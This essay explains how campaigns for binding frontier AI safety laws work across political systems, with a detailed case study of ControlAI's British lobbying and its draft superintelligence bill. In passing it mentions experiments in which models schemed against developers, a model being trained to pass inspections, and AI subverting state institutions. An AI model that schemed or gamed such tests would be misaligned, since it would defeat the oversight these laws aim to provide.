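# How campaigns for binding AI safety laws work in different political systems

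## How AI safety rules become law in different political systems

AI safety laws place duties on the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are meant to prevent severe harm, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, a major cyberattack, or the loss of human control over an AI system. Campaigners in many countries have pressed for such laws since 2023. Their task differs a good deal from place to place because constitutions differ over who may propose a law, who decides when the legislature debates it, and who can stop it.

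### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty or an enforcement power, whereas a voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can usually drop without breaking the law. The best-known example of a voluntary commitment is the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which 20 leading AI companies signed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of frontier AI rules up to June 2026. It reports that one project that grades companies on the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. These grades are one group's judgement, but nothing obliges a company with a poor grade to improve, and this is much of the campaigners' case for legislation. Companies answer that they need flexible rules they can fit to their own products, and CSIS accepts that this preference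 does not necessarily mean they want less safety.

Binding rules can require little of developers. The frontier AI laws of California and New York, for example, mainly require them to disclose the precautions they take. The European Union combines binding and voluntary rules. Its AI Act sets broadly worded duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes in detail how a company can meet them.

Campaigners ask for duties of very different weight:

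- A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. All nine sets of rules in the CSIS comparison include one, and all expect the developer to publish it, at least in redacted form.
- Incident reporting obliges a developer to tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong. Deadlines run from 24 hours, where someone faces imminent death or serious injury, to 15 days.
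- A third-party audit is a check by an independent body of whether a developer meets its safety duties. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that companies should not "grade their own homework". Legislators in California and New York nevertheless took this duty out of their bills before passage, while those in Illinois kept it.
- A power to halt a model would let someone shut it down, or oblige the developer to do so, if it became too dangerous. A Californian bill contained such a duty until the governor vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS found it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.
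- A ban on superintelligence would forbid the development of AI that surpasses humans at most cognitive tasks, though each bill defines the term in its own way. None of the nine sets of rules contains one.

Support declines towards the end of this list. CSIS concludes that in the US states, the most demanding proposals failed and those closest to existing industry practice became law.

### Compute thresholds

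Lawmakers also have to decide which models a law covers. Many use a compute threshold, which applies the law to models trained with more than a set total number of operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running for a week to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. It would need ten times as many to reach 10^26, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which several US states later took up. Chips do not run at full speed throughout real training runs, so a developer would need more chips than this in practice.

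Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds largely on practical grounds. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and how well it predicts data, and better prediction tends to go with greater capability. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. The company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small firms and universities.

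Training compute remains a crude proxy for danger. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability, so regulators have reason to lower a fixed threshold as increasingly capable models fall below it. But cheaper computing also brings smaller firms above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Work on a model after its main training run can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler nonetheless advised regulators to count only the main run, partly because later fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute. That advice is now outdated, since developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning after the main run. Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, compute used in these later stages counts too.

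For these reasons Heim and Koessler want the threshold to serve as a first filter. A developer that crosses it would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine the precautions. In his 2024 veto, Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised the opposite worry, that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security about small ones. The EU deals with this by letting its AI Office designate models below the threshold for the same rules. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above the 10^26-operation threshold and around fifteen between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. All three came out in 2025, so the count probably misses newer models that have no public compute estimate.

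### Two distinctions between political systems

In a unitary state, the national legislature holds final lawmaking power, even if it has delegated some powers to regions. In a federal state, the constitution divides lawmaking power between national and regional governments. Either kind of state can be parliamentary or presidential. In a parliamentary system, the government holds office only while the legislature supports it. In a presidential system, voters choose the head of government separately from the legislature, and the president can usually veto its bills.

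Whether a country is federal is a separate question from whether it is presidential or parliamentary, though the two are easy to confuse because the United States is both federal and presidential and Britain is neither. Bulmer (2017), in *Federalism*, a primer for people who draft constitutions, notes that federal systems exist with presidential, parliamentary and mixed executives. Lijphart (2012), in *Patterns of Democracy*, found that ten institutional features of 36 democracies fell into two separate groups. One concerns parties and the executive, for instance whether one party governs alone or several share power. The other concerns federalism and features that tend to accompany it, such as a strong second chamber and courts that can strike down laws. The first group does not exactly match the parliamentary–presidential divide, but the difference between the groups matters to campaigners.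 Coalition parties share power face to face in the same cabinet and committees, while federalism and second chambers split power between institutions that may have little contact with each other, so each institution needs its own campaign.

Britain and Japan are unitary and parliamentary. South Korea is unitary and presidential. Canada, Australia and Germany are federal and parliamentary. The United States is federal and presidential, and each of its states also follows the presidential pattern, with a governor who can veto bills. The European Union fits neither distinction, and Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, calls it a blatant exception to all the traditional classifications.

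The table gives the ordinary rules and leaves out many exceptions.

| System | Who may introduce a bill | Who controls the timetable | Who can block it | May regions legislate on AI models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ministers; any member of either house | The government, for most of the Commons' time | A Commons majority; the Lords can only delay | Only in devolved fields, and Westminster can override them |
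| Japan | The cabinet; groups of legislators | Each house's steering committee, where the parties bargain | Either house, though two-thirds of the lower house can override the upper | Only by local ordinances within national law |
| South Korea | The government; any ten legislators | The speaker and party leaders, with committee chairs | A majority of the single chamber; the president, subject to a two-thirds override | Only by local ordinances within national law |
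| Canada | Ministers; any member of either house | The government, for most of the Commons' time | A Commons majority; the Senate, which rarely does | Yes, within provincial powers such as property and civil rights |
| Australia | Ministers; any member of either house | The government in the lower house; the Senate sets its own | Either house | Yes, but valid national law prevails in a conflict |
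| Germany | The government; groups of Bundestag members; the Bundesrat | The party groups in the Bundestag, by agreement | A Bundestag majority; the Bundesrat, on bills that need its consent | Only where federal and EU law leave room |
| US Congress | Members of Congress only | Majority leaders in each house | Either house; 41 senators, on most bills; the president, subject to a two-thirds override | Yes, unless Congress preempts state law |
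| A US state | State legislators; in some states, voters by petition | Leaders of each chamber | Either chamber; the governor, subject to an override | The state is itself the region |
| European Union | The Commission, with few exceptions | Parliament and Council, each for itself | A majority in Parliament; a large enough minority of states in the Council | Member states may, where EU law leaves room |

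The factors in the first two columns largely determine which bill or procedure a campaign can use to get its proposal into law. In a parliamentary system the strongest option is a government bill, which ministers introduce and can find time for. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) reported, drawing on a 1986 survey, that in more than half of all countries the government introduced over 90% of bills, and that most of these passed. The figures are old, but the pattern is still familiar. A private member's bill, which comes from a legislator who is not a minister, usually gets little time for debate. Campaigners often use one to put an idea on record or to press ministers to act.

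Campaigners can also seek to amend another bill. This is most attractive when the legislature has to pass that bill anyway, as with an annual budget or defence bill, because opponents then have to defeat the amendment without defeating the whole bill. Governments can sometimes issue regulations under existing laws, which avoids a new bill but limits them to the powers those laws grant. The South Korean government can introduce its own bills, but American campaigners cannot ask the president to introduce one because only members of Congress may do so.

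### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a well-known theory of blocking, which the table covers in one column. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the law can change. Tsebelis distinguishes institutional veto players, which the constitution creates, such as a president or a second chamber, from partisan ones, which are the parties in a governing coalition. He predicts that changing the law becomes harder as the number of veto players rises, as their views grow further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. Internal unity matters because a proposal needs only a majority of a party's members, so a party whose members disagree leaves more room for a deal.

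On a hypothetical scale of AI laws, 0 is no binding rule, which is the current position, and 10 is a very strict one. A governing party whose ideal is 2 prefers anything between 0 and 4 to the current position, since every point in that range is closer to 2 than 0 is. Its coalition partner, whose ideal is 6, prefers anything above 0, so the two can agree on any law between 0 and 4. Which law they choose depends on who writes the proposal. The first party would propose 2, and the partner would propose just under 4 if it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

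If a second chamber with an ideal of 1 can also block, the range halves, because that chamber accepts nothing above 2. Adding a player with an ideal of 5 changes nothing, because its ideal lies between those of existing players. Adding a player who is content with 0 eliminates the range.

Tsebelis counts one veto player in Britain under a single-party government, leaving out the House of Lords because it can only delay bills. The United States generally has three: the House, the Senate and the president. Germany has one or two institutional veto players, depending on whether a bill needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the regional governments. Each party in the governing coalition also counts as a veto player. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) points out that Australia's Senate can reject any bill, even a money bill. The number of veto players can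 also change without a change to the constitution. In Japan, by Tsebelis's count, it rose from one to three in 1989, when the ruling party lost its majority in the upper house and turned to two smaller parties for support.

Having few veto players makes change possible but does not ensure it. A British government that does not want an AI law can block one on its own. It also needs few allies to repeal a law that its predecessor passed, whereas a law passed by the US Congress is about as hard to remove as it was to enact. Tsebelis does not say which arrangement is better, since people will want a system that moves quickly only if they dislike the current law. Opponents of AI regulation can fairly say that many vetoes protect a young industry from hasty rules. Supporters can reply that the technology will keep advancing while legislators deliberate.

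### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that each veto player agrees to a bill with probability 0.7 and decides independently. The probability that all of them agree is 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) with two players, about 0.34 with three, and about 0.17 with five. So a bill that each player would probably accept is still likely to fail if all five must agree.

Vetoes are not independent in practice, mainly because of party discipline. If one party controls both chambers and its legislators vote as their leaders ask, the second vote nearly always follows the first, so two chambers that each agree 70% of the time will agree together almost as often. Tsebelis's absorption rule accounts for this by counting two institutions with the same political make-up as one. Rivalry makes joint agreement less likely. Ganghof notes that an opposition party may refuse a bill it rather likes, because voters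 would give the government the credit. Two players who each agree 70% of the time can agree together as rarely as 40% of the time if their refusals never coincide. For five such players, the chance that all agree can be anywhere from 0 to 70%, so the number of vetoes means little until one knows which parties hold them.

Sponsors can raise each player's 0.7 probability of accepting a bill by softening it. If each of five independent players accepts the softened bill with probability 0.9, its overall chance rises from 0.17 to 0.59. This may be part of why audits and shutdown duties so often disappear from bills before a vote.

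Federalism tends to add a veto at the national level, but it also gives campaigners more places to start. If ten regions each had an independent one-in-ten chance of passing a law, the chance that at least one would pass it would be about 65%. Bulmer counts regional experiments among the advantages of federalism and gives the example of Massachusetts, which set up a broad health insurance scheme in 2006 when the country as a whole had none. The disadvantages include overlapping or contradictory rules, and a race to the bottom in which regions compete for investment by asking less of companies.

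### How well the theory holds up

The evidence for Tsebelis's predictions is mixed. In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) studied about 5,600 government reforms in 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. They found no support for the theory when they analysed all types of government together. They did find that wide differences between coalition parties reduced the number of reforms in minimal winning coalitions, which have a majority but would lose it if any party left. The study is only indirect evidence about AI laws because it covered welfare, labour, economic and tax reforms. It also covered only parliamentary democracies, so it does not test the theory in presidential systems such as the United States and South Korea.

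Ganghof's more basic objection is that the theory depends on what each veto player wants, which nobody can measure well. Researchers mostly rely on rough scores of where parties stand between left and right, which may be a poor guide to their views on a particular law. If a prediction fails, defenders of the theory can always blame the scores. Preferences can also change, and a shock may change everyone's at once. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, a left-wing government in Australia cut taxes on companies and high earners too, even though the Senate could have stopped it. Ganghof argues that the shock changed what politicians of all parties believed about the effects of high rates, so the number of vetoes hardly mattered.

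This objection seems too strong for some subjects, but it plausibly applies to AI, since a new model can change people's beliefs about the risks within weeks.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House had until then opposed most AI regulation. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered requiring developers to submit such models for government review before release, but settled for a voluntary scheme in June.

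## Britain: recruiting members of parliament one at a time

A British government with a majority can pass or block an AI law on its own. But ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has spent most of its effort in Britain on politicians outside the government: backbench MPs, members of the House of Lords (peers), and members of the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its staff usually meet them one at a time and ask each to sign a short public statement.

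### The organisation and its method

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. The organisation had between 9 and 15 full-time staff during 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on the British legislatures. These figures come from an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people seeking the most cost-effective ways to do good. In a post about ControlAI's results, Miotti (2026) calls its budget small for the scale of the problem, but gives no figure and names no donors. Miotti expects awareness among legislators to lead to national bans on superintelligence and to international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. ControlAI now uses the same method in Canada, Germany and the United States.

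Leticia García Martínez, who leads the work with British parliamentarians, described the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI. This was slow, so she began sending unsolicited emails, with reminders to those who did not answer. Parliamentarians who accept get a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two staff members.

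The briefing starts from a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. García Martínez hands over a list of the people who signed it. She reasons that a stranger from a campaign group who warns of extinction will have to prove it on the spot, whereas the names make the listener want to know why these people are worried. She then explains that developers don't fully understand AI systems because they train them instead of programming them line by line. She may also bring up experiments in which models schemed against their developers, or compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before anyone uses them. She ends by asking for a signature and an introduction to a colleague. ControlAI later encourages signatories to speak publicly and act in Parliament.

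ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. It reports the experts' warning about extinction, praises specialised AI, and asserts that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It then asks the government to keep Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. It does not ask for a ban on superintelligence, so a signature is not evidence of support for one. Some signatories do want a ban, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, who argued for one in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI (Browne (2026)). Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, also signed, but in a January 2026 debate he asked only for agreed definitions and better international coordination.

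ControlAI's own proposals go well beyond the statement. In a post on the forum LessWrong, García Martínez (leticiagarcia, 2025) described a regulator that would license training runs above 10^25 operations and could forbid the development of superintelligence. ControlAI also drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

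People can write to their representatives through a tool on ControlAI's website. According to Miotti, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had sent over 160,000 messages by January 2026. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list have sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these led to only 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. García Martínez thinks the emails also made the subject more prominent for MPs, which this estimate would not capture.

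### How many signed

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, had signed. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and had no vote on bills at Westminster. Scotland and Wales were due to elect new parliaments two days later, so some of these 32 may since have lost their seats.

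The share of those briefed who signed is harder to work out. Dividing the 125 signatories by the little over 160 meetings ControlAI had held by then gives about 78%, which is too high because some people signed without a meeting. lgonza gives a rate of 48.5% among those who did not already support the campaign when they were briefed. García Martínez had reported one in three in May 2025, so it seems that the briefings became more persuasive or the later audience was more receptive.

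Even if all 160 meetings were first briefings, a rate of 48.5% would account for only about 78 signatures. About 47 people must then have signed for other reasons, and few of them did so because of constituents' emails. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that parliamentarians began to recruit each other after the first 40 to 50 supporters, which is a likely explanation for the rest.

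The rate also leaves out lawmakers who ignored ControlAI's emails. Miotti says ControlAI wrote to all lawmakers, and fewer than one in ten have signed.

The campaign gained signatures more slowly after the end of 2025. Until then, the dates fit García Martínez's claim, made in early 2026, that the message was spreading faster and faster. About two dozen of those briefed had signed by mid-May 2025, and the total passed 100 in the second week of December, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, which works out to roughly 11 new signatures a month. From then until May 2026, the campaign gained about 5 a month. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the total at more than 125. Perhaps the most receptive people had already signed, or the staff had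 turned to debates and amendments.

Nearly all these figures come from ControlAI or people close to it, and the press has mostly repeated them. ControlAI publishes about 120 names, so outsiders can check the signatures, but not the number of briefings or the share of those briefed who signed.

### The Forum evaluation

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Four concerned climate change: Zero Hour, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, Greenpeace's Climate Vote and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group, whose members oppose net zero policies. The others were the Conservative Environment Network, the People's Pledge for a referendum on EU membership, the development charity Results UK, and a pledge for local councillors on Palestinian rights. For each campaign, they estimated how many politicians had joined, how long this took,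 how many staff worked on it, and what advantages it started with, such as founders with contacts in Parliament.

They found that ControlAI had recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 per staff member working on Parliament. They ranked it among the fastest and most efficient campaigns, noted that it was the only one that started with none of the advantages on their list, and recommended that donors give it more money.

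This assessment is openly sympathetic. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI supplied much of the data about itself and had a chance to comment on the draft.

ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, but the People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs. The last column of the table therefore counts only MPs, which makes the comparison less flattering to ControlAI.

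| Campaign | Signatories | Period | Signatories a year | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs, 54 peers | about 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

On this measure ControlAI is level with Zero Hour and well behind the other two. The evaluation counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first requests for signatures to September 2024, which would lower ControlAI's overall rate from 94 to 75 a year. ControlAI was also not clearly more efficient. Zero Hour had one or two staff working on Parliament, so each recruited between 22 and 45 parliamentarians a year, and ControlAI's figure of 31 falls within that range.

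On the other hand, climate change was a familiar cause when those campaigns began, while most of the parliamentarians ControlAI met knew little about AI. About 200,000 people wrote letters supporting The Big Ask, and MPs only had to sign an early day motion, a formal proposal that the Commons rarely debates. ControlAI's total still looks impressive for about three people who started without contacts.

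lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that they cannot separate the method from the skill of the people using it, or tell how many signatories would have reached the same view anyway. They also warn that signatures are not policy. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the Big Ask began, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008, but that campaign won over 64% of MPs. Support can also disappear at an election. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 in 2024.

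### Why backbenchers listen and ministers need not

An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and many peers have none. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot. A free briefing is useful to people with so few staff and such limited knowledge of AI. Parliamentarians' reactions usually depended more on their background, such as training in computer science or earlier work on a related law, than on their party, although she had expected the parties to react differently.

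The parliamentary system helps too. Each MP represents a single constituency and has reason to take letters from constituents seriously. Peers do not face elections, and many belong to no party. Members of either house can sign a statement without a minister's permission. They can also ask questions, seek debates and propose amendments.

None of this obliges a government to make time for a bill, and party managers, called whips, expect MPs to vote with their party. The statement does not commit signatories to any particular bill, so an MP can sign it and later vote against an AI bill without breaking a promise.

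Backbenchers can still change the policy of a government that fears them. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their whips and voted for a referendum on EU membership. The motion lost heavily, but 15 months later David Cameron promised a referendum. The rebels were a large bloc within the governing party, and in one poll 61% of the public supported their cause. The MPs who back ControlAI's statement are fewer and belong to several parties, and none has yet had to defy a whip over it.

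AI companies concentrate on ministers, who hear far more from the industry than from ControlAI. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. The comparison is loose because ControlAI was mainly seeking out backbenchers and the official records omit informal contacts. ControlAI says it has also briefed the Prime Minister's office.

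### Did the campaign cause the debates?

Miotti says that ControlAI's work led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. García Martínez also lists calls for a ban in Commons debates in December 2025 as a result of the campaign. Readers can partly check these claims in the official record, because speakers often thank those who helped them.

The main debate in December took place on the 10th in Westminster Hall, a second House of Commons debating chamber where MPs can discuss a subject but not vote on it. Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the official record, has the full text. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the debate and thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of the campaign group PauseAI for helping to prepare it. He also urged MPs to read a briefing PauseAI had sent them.

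Mohamed is not on ControlAI's list of supporters, though four other speakers and the chair are. One of them, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, called for a global prohibition on superintelligence. Another, Sarah Russell, noticed people from ControlAI in the public gallery. Most MPs used their three minutes for other subjects, such as chatbots that give health advice, deepfakes, fraud and copyright. On this evidence, Mohamed and PauseAI contributed more to the debate than ControlAI did.

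PauseAI UK is the British branch of an international volunteer movement that wants a pause in developing the most powerful AI. Like ControlAI, it lobbies parliamentarians, but it also organises street protests and publicly pressures particular companies. In August 2025 it published an open letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing a model without details of its safety tests. It contributed to the December debate by helping an MP who was already willing to raise the subject.

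ControlAI can more plausibly claim credit for the debate of 8 January 2026, which Parallel Parliament (2026) also reproduces. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, thanked ControlAI for its support in preparing his opening speech. Like ControlAI, he asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international ban. Of the 12 speakers other than the minister, 9 are on ControlAI's list of supporters. But Fairfax might well have sought a debate without ControlAI. He described a lifelong interest in AI, which he had first raised in the Lords in his twenties, and his question to the government quoted a recent warning from the head of MI5.

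The debate of 29 January, whose text is also on Parallel Parliament (2026), concerned an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Labour opened it and thanked ControlAI for its support, but only 4 of the 10 speakers other than the minister are on its list. Several of the rest opposed a moratorium or doubted that one could work:

- Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable. He preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on whether to make companies open their models to government testing.
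- Baroness Neville-Jones found it highly desirable but saw no chance of it while Donald Trump was president.
- Lord Markham argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, so a one-sided halt could hand victory to North Korea or al-Qaeda.

Hunt had asked for an international agreement, and pointed out that rival states signed a nuclear arms treaty in the 1980s and a chemical weapons ban in the 1990s.

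The record therefore shows that ControlAI helped the peers who opened both January debates, but not that the debates happened because of its help. The published list is also more recent than the debates, so some speakers may have signed afterwards. lgonza argues that ControlAI must have been the major contributor, because parliamentarians in no other country have acknowledged extinction risk so strongly. But Britain had also hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and set up a public institute to test AI models, and both probably made its parliamentarians more willing to listen.

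Ministers gave much the same answer in all three debates. They wanted existing regulators to deal with most AI where people use it, and they would not promise a bill. Lord Leong, who replied on 8 January, added that he personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in a single AI bill. In the summer of 2026 a new prime minister appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. Baroness Berger, a leading figure in ControlAI's campaign, told Ahmed that this was significant, but there is no evidence that the campaign led to the appointment.

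### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that signing the statement takes little commitment, because it attributes the warning about extinction to other people and asks for something Labour had already promised. García Martínez can reply that the staffers and MPs who first saw it told her nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". Signatories' later actions are better evidence of commitment. lgonza counts 20 public statements on extinction risk that came out of the briefings, so at most 16% of the signatories had made one. Sobel and two other signatories, John McDonnell of Labour and Sir Desmond Swayne of the Conservatives, also backed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, which ControlAI describes in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. A few active members can put a proposal before Parliament, but passing it takes far more.

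Warnings of extinction may also put people off. One reader of García Martínez's post on LessWrong complained that critics of AI sound too technical and apocalyptic, and urged them to win over the general public first. The rising share of signatures suggests the warning does not repel most of those who hear it in a briefing, but it is not evidence about parliamentarians who never replied. Some who took part in the debates were plainly unconvinced. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party said there was a lot of hype about human-level AI, and she spent her speech on power cuts and unreliable data instead.

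Another reader objected that if fear moves parliamentarians this easily, lobbyists who can offer them something will move them further. A third replied that this would be true only if parliamentarians followed whoever reached them first. The debate of 29 January partly supports the third reader, since several peers listened to the case for a moratorium and rejected it.

Donors may also skew the agenda. If they mainly fear extinction, their money may draw Parliament's attention away from harms people already suffer, which took up most of the December debate. ControlAI's supporters can answer that the industry spends far more on lobbying, and that several MPs and their staff told García Martínez it was refreshing to hear from someone about the risks. They can also cite a YouGov poll in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before release. But ControlAI worked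 with YouGov on that poll, and support for safety tests does not show that the public ranks extinction above other harms. Parliamentarians can take up both subjects, as Baroness Foster, a signatory, did on 8 January when she spoke about superintelligence and unregulated AI toys for young children.

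## Britain: backbench bills, amendments and committee reports

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won that year's election, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, repeated the aim in vaguer terms and named no bill. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) pointed out in December 2025 that ministers had still not introduced one, and put this down to competing priorities. A year later they still had not. In July 2026, a minister answering a question about AI legislation in the House of Lords talked about a forthcoming "regulation for growth" bill. The answer, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presents the bill as a way to seize the opportunities of AI.

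Backbenchers and peers have proposed their own bills and amendments to a government bill. They have also pressed for legislation through select committees, the cross-party groups that examine a department or a subject.

### Lord Holmes's bills

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his first Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023, before Labour took office. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them. The bill covered AI across the whole economy, so businesses that only use AI would also have had duties. In his speech opening the debate on the bill, Holmes called for rules based on principles and outcomes (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024). The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but Parliament dissolved for the election before the Commons could consider it.

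Holmes introduced a second version of his bill on 4 March 2025. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists no later stage, and private members' bills lapse when the parliamentary session ends, which happened in spring 2026. Parallel Parliament (2026) shows that he returned to the subject that June with a short debate on whether Britain needs a cross-sector AI bill.

The first bill got further than any other backbench proposal on AI, but a private member's bill can pass the Lords without causing the government much trouble, because ministers can let it through there and then give it no time in the Commons.

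### What the superintelligence bill would do

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. An MP needs only a title and a short summary to introduce a bill, so the detail comes from the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft published by the campaign group ControlAI.

The draft defines a superintelligent system by the danger it poses to the state. The term covers any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, get round or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. How it compares with humans at cognitive tasks does not matter. A court might find this easier to apply than a test of intelligence, but a law that took effect only once such a system existed would come too late. The draft therefore also regulates three kinds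 of "precursor":

- *Resources* are the inputs a developer needs. The Home Secretary would have to put computing power on the list and could add others.
- *Skills* are abilities that a system can use with little human direction. The draft names four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons.
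- *Accelerants* are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The only one named is automated AI research, in which an AI system shapes the aims or methods and no human has approved them before each main stage.

The law would have no compute threshold, although ControlAI had earlier proposed licences for training runs above 10^25 operations. A small model that was very good at hacking would therefore be covered. This approach tracks danger more closely than a count of operations does, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them.

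It would be a crime to develop a superintelligent system intentionally or recklessly, to help someone else do so, or to deploy or operate one. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that they meant well or had followed a voluntary code. If their work materially improved one of the four skills, a court would presume a substantial risk. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

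Some of this would affect current work. Under the draft, deliberately improving a model's ability to break into computers counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and there is no exception for companies that build such models to find weaknesses before criminals do. The ban on automated research might also have an immediate effect, since AI companies already use AI to build their next models. They could comply by having a person approve each stage, which would slow the work down, and ControlAI would presumably be content with that.

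Under the monitoring rules, the Home Secretary would designate the largest suppliers of computing power, which would have to record who their customers are, how much each one uses and, as far as they know, what for. All suppliers, designated or not, would have to report any customer they suspected of breaking the law. Inspectors could enter business premises and test models. They could also bar the developer from watching the tests, which would make it harder to train a model to pass them. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity that seemed to break the law and added to the risk. If a model's skills neared a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop for six months at a time, even if it had broken no law.

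| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system; automating AI research | Life imprisonment for a person; for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and possible daily fines |
| Failing to take the precautions that ministers prescribe | A fine, at a level ministers would set |
| Hiding information, obstructing inspectors or disobeying an order | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
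| Failing to keep or supply records of computing power | A civil penalty in proportion to the failure |

The percentage would set the limit for any company with a turnover above £180 million. If someone were convicted of developing, deploying or operating such a system, the court would also have to confiscate the model, its training data and the hardware, and normally order their destruction. Developers would have some protections. Ministers would have to publish their reasons for each precaution and keep the burden in proportion to the risk, and companies that reported accidents could escape prosecution if they had taken prescribed measures to prevent those accidents.

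The draft needs more work. For instance, its penalty for ignoring precautions refers to a subsection about ministers' reviews instead of the one that creates the offence. A bill committee could easily correct errors like this, but the breadth of the precursor offences is a policy question that would need substantial debate.

The offences apply only where a substantial part of the activity takes place in Britain. A company that trained a superintelligent system entirely in Texas would commit no crime, though anyone who then ran it in a British data centre would. The draft therefore also requires ministers to seek a worldwide ban and convene at least two ministerial meetings a year on the subject.

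### What happened to it

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher ten minutes in the main chamber to argue for a new law. An opponent may reply for the same length of time. The House usually lets the MP introduce the bill, since this commits nobody to supporting it. The procedure gives an MP a better audience than most backbench business. Sobel used it to present superintelligence as a threat to sovereignty, and Pinsent Masons quotes the MP's description of it as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

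The sponsor then has to name a Friday for the second reading, and most such bills stall at this stage. The Commons sets aside 13 Fridays a session for private members' bills and gives priority to those from 20 MPs drawn in a ballot. Ten Minute Rule bills come after these. According to Parallel Parliament, a bill without a high place on the day's list is unlikely to progress if anyone objects to it, and often only the ballot bills get the chance to progress.

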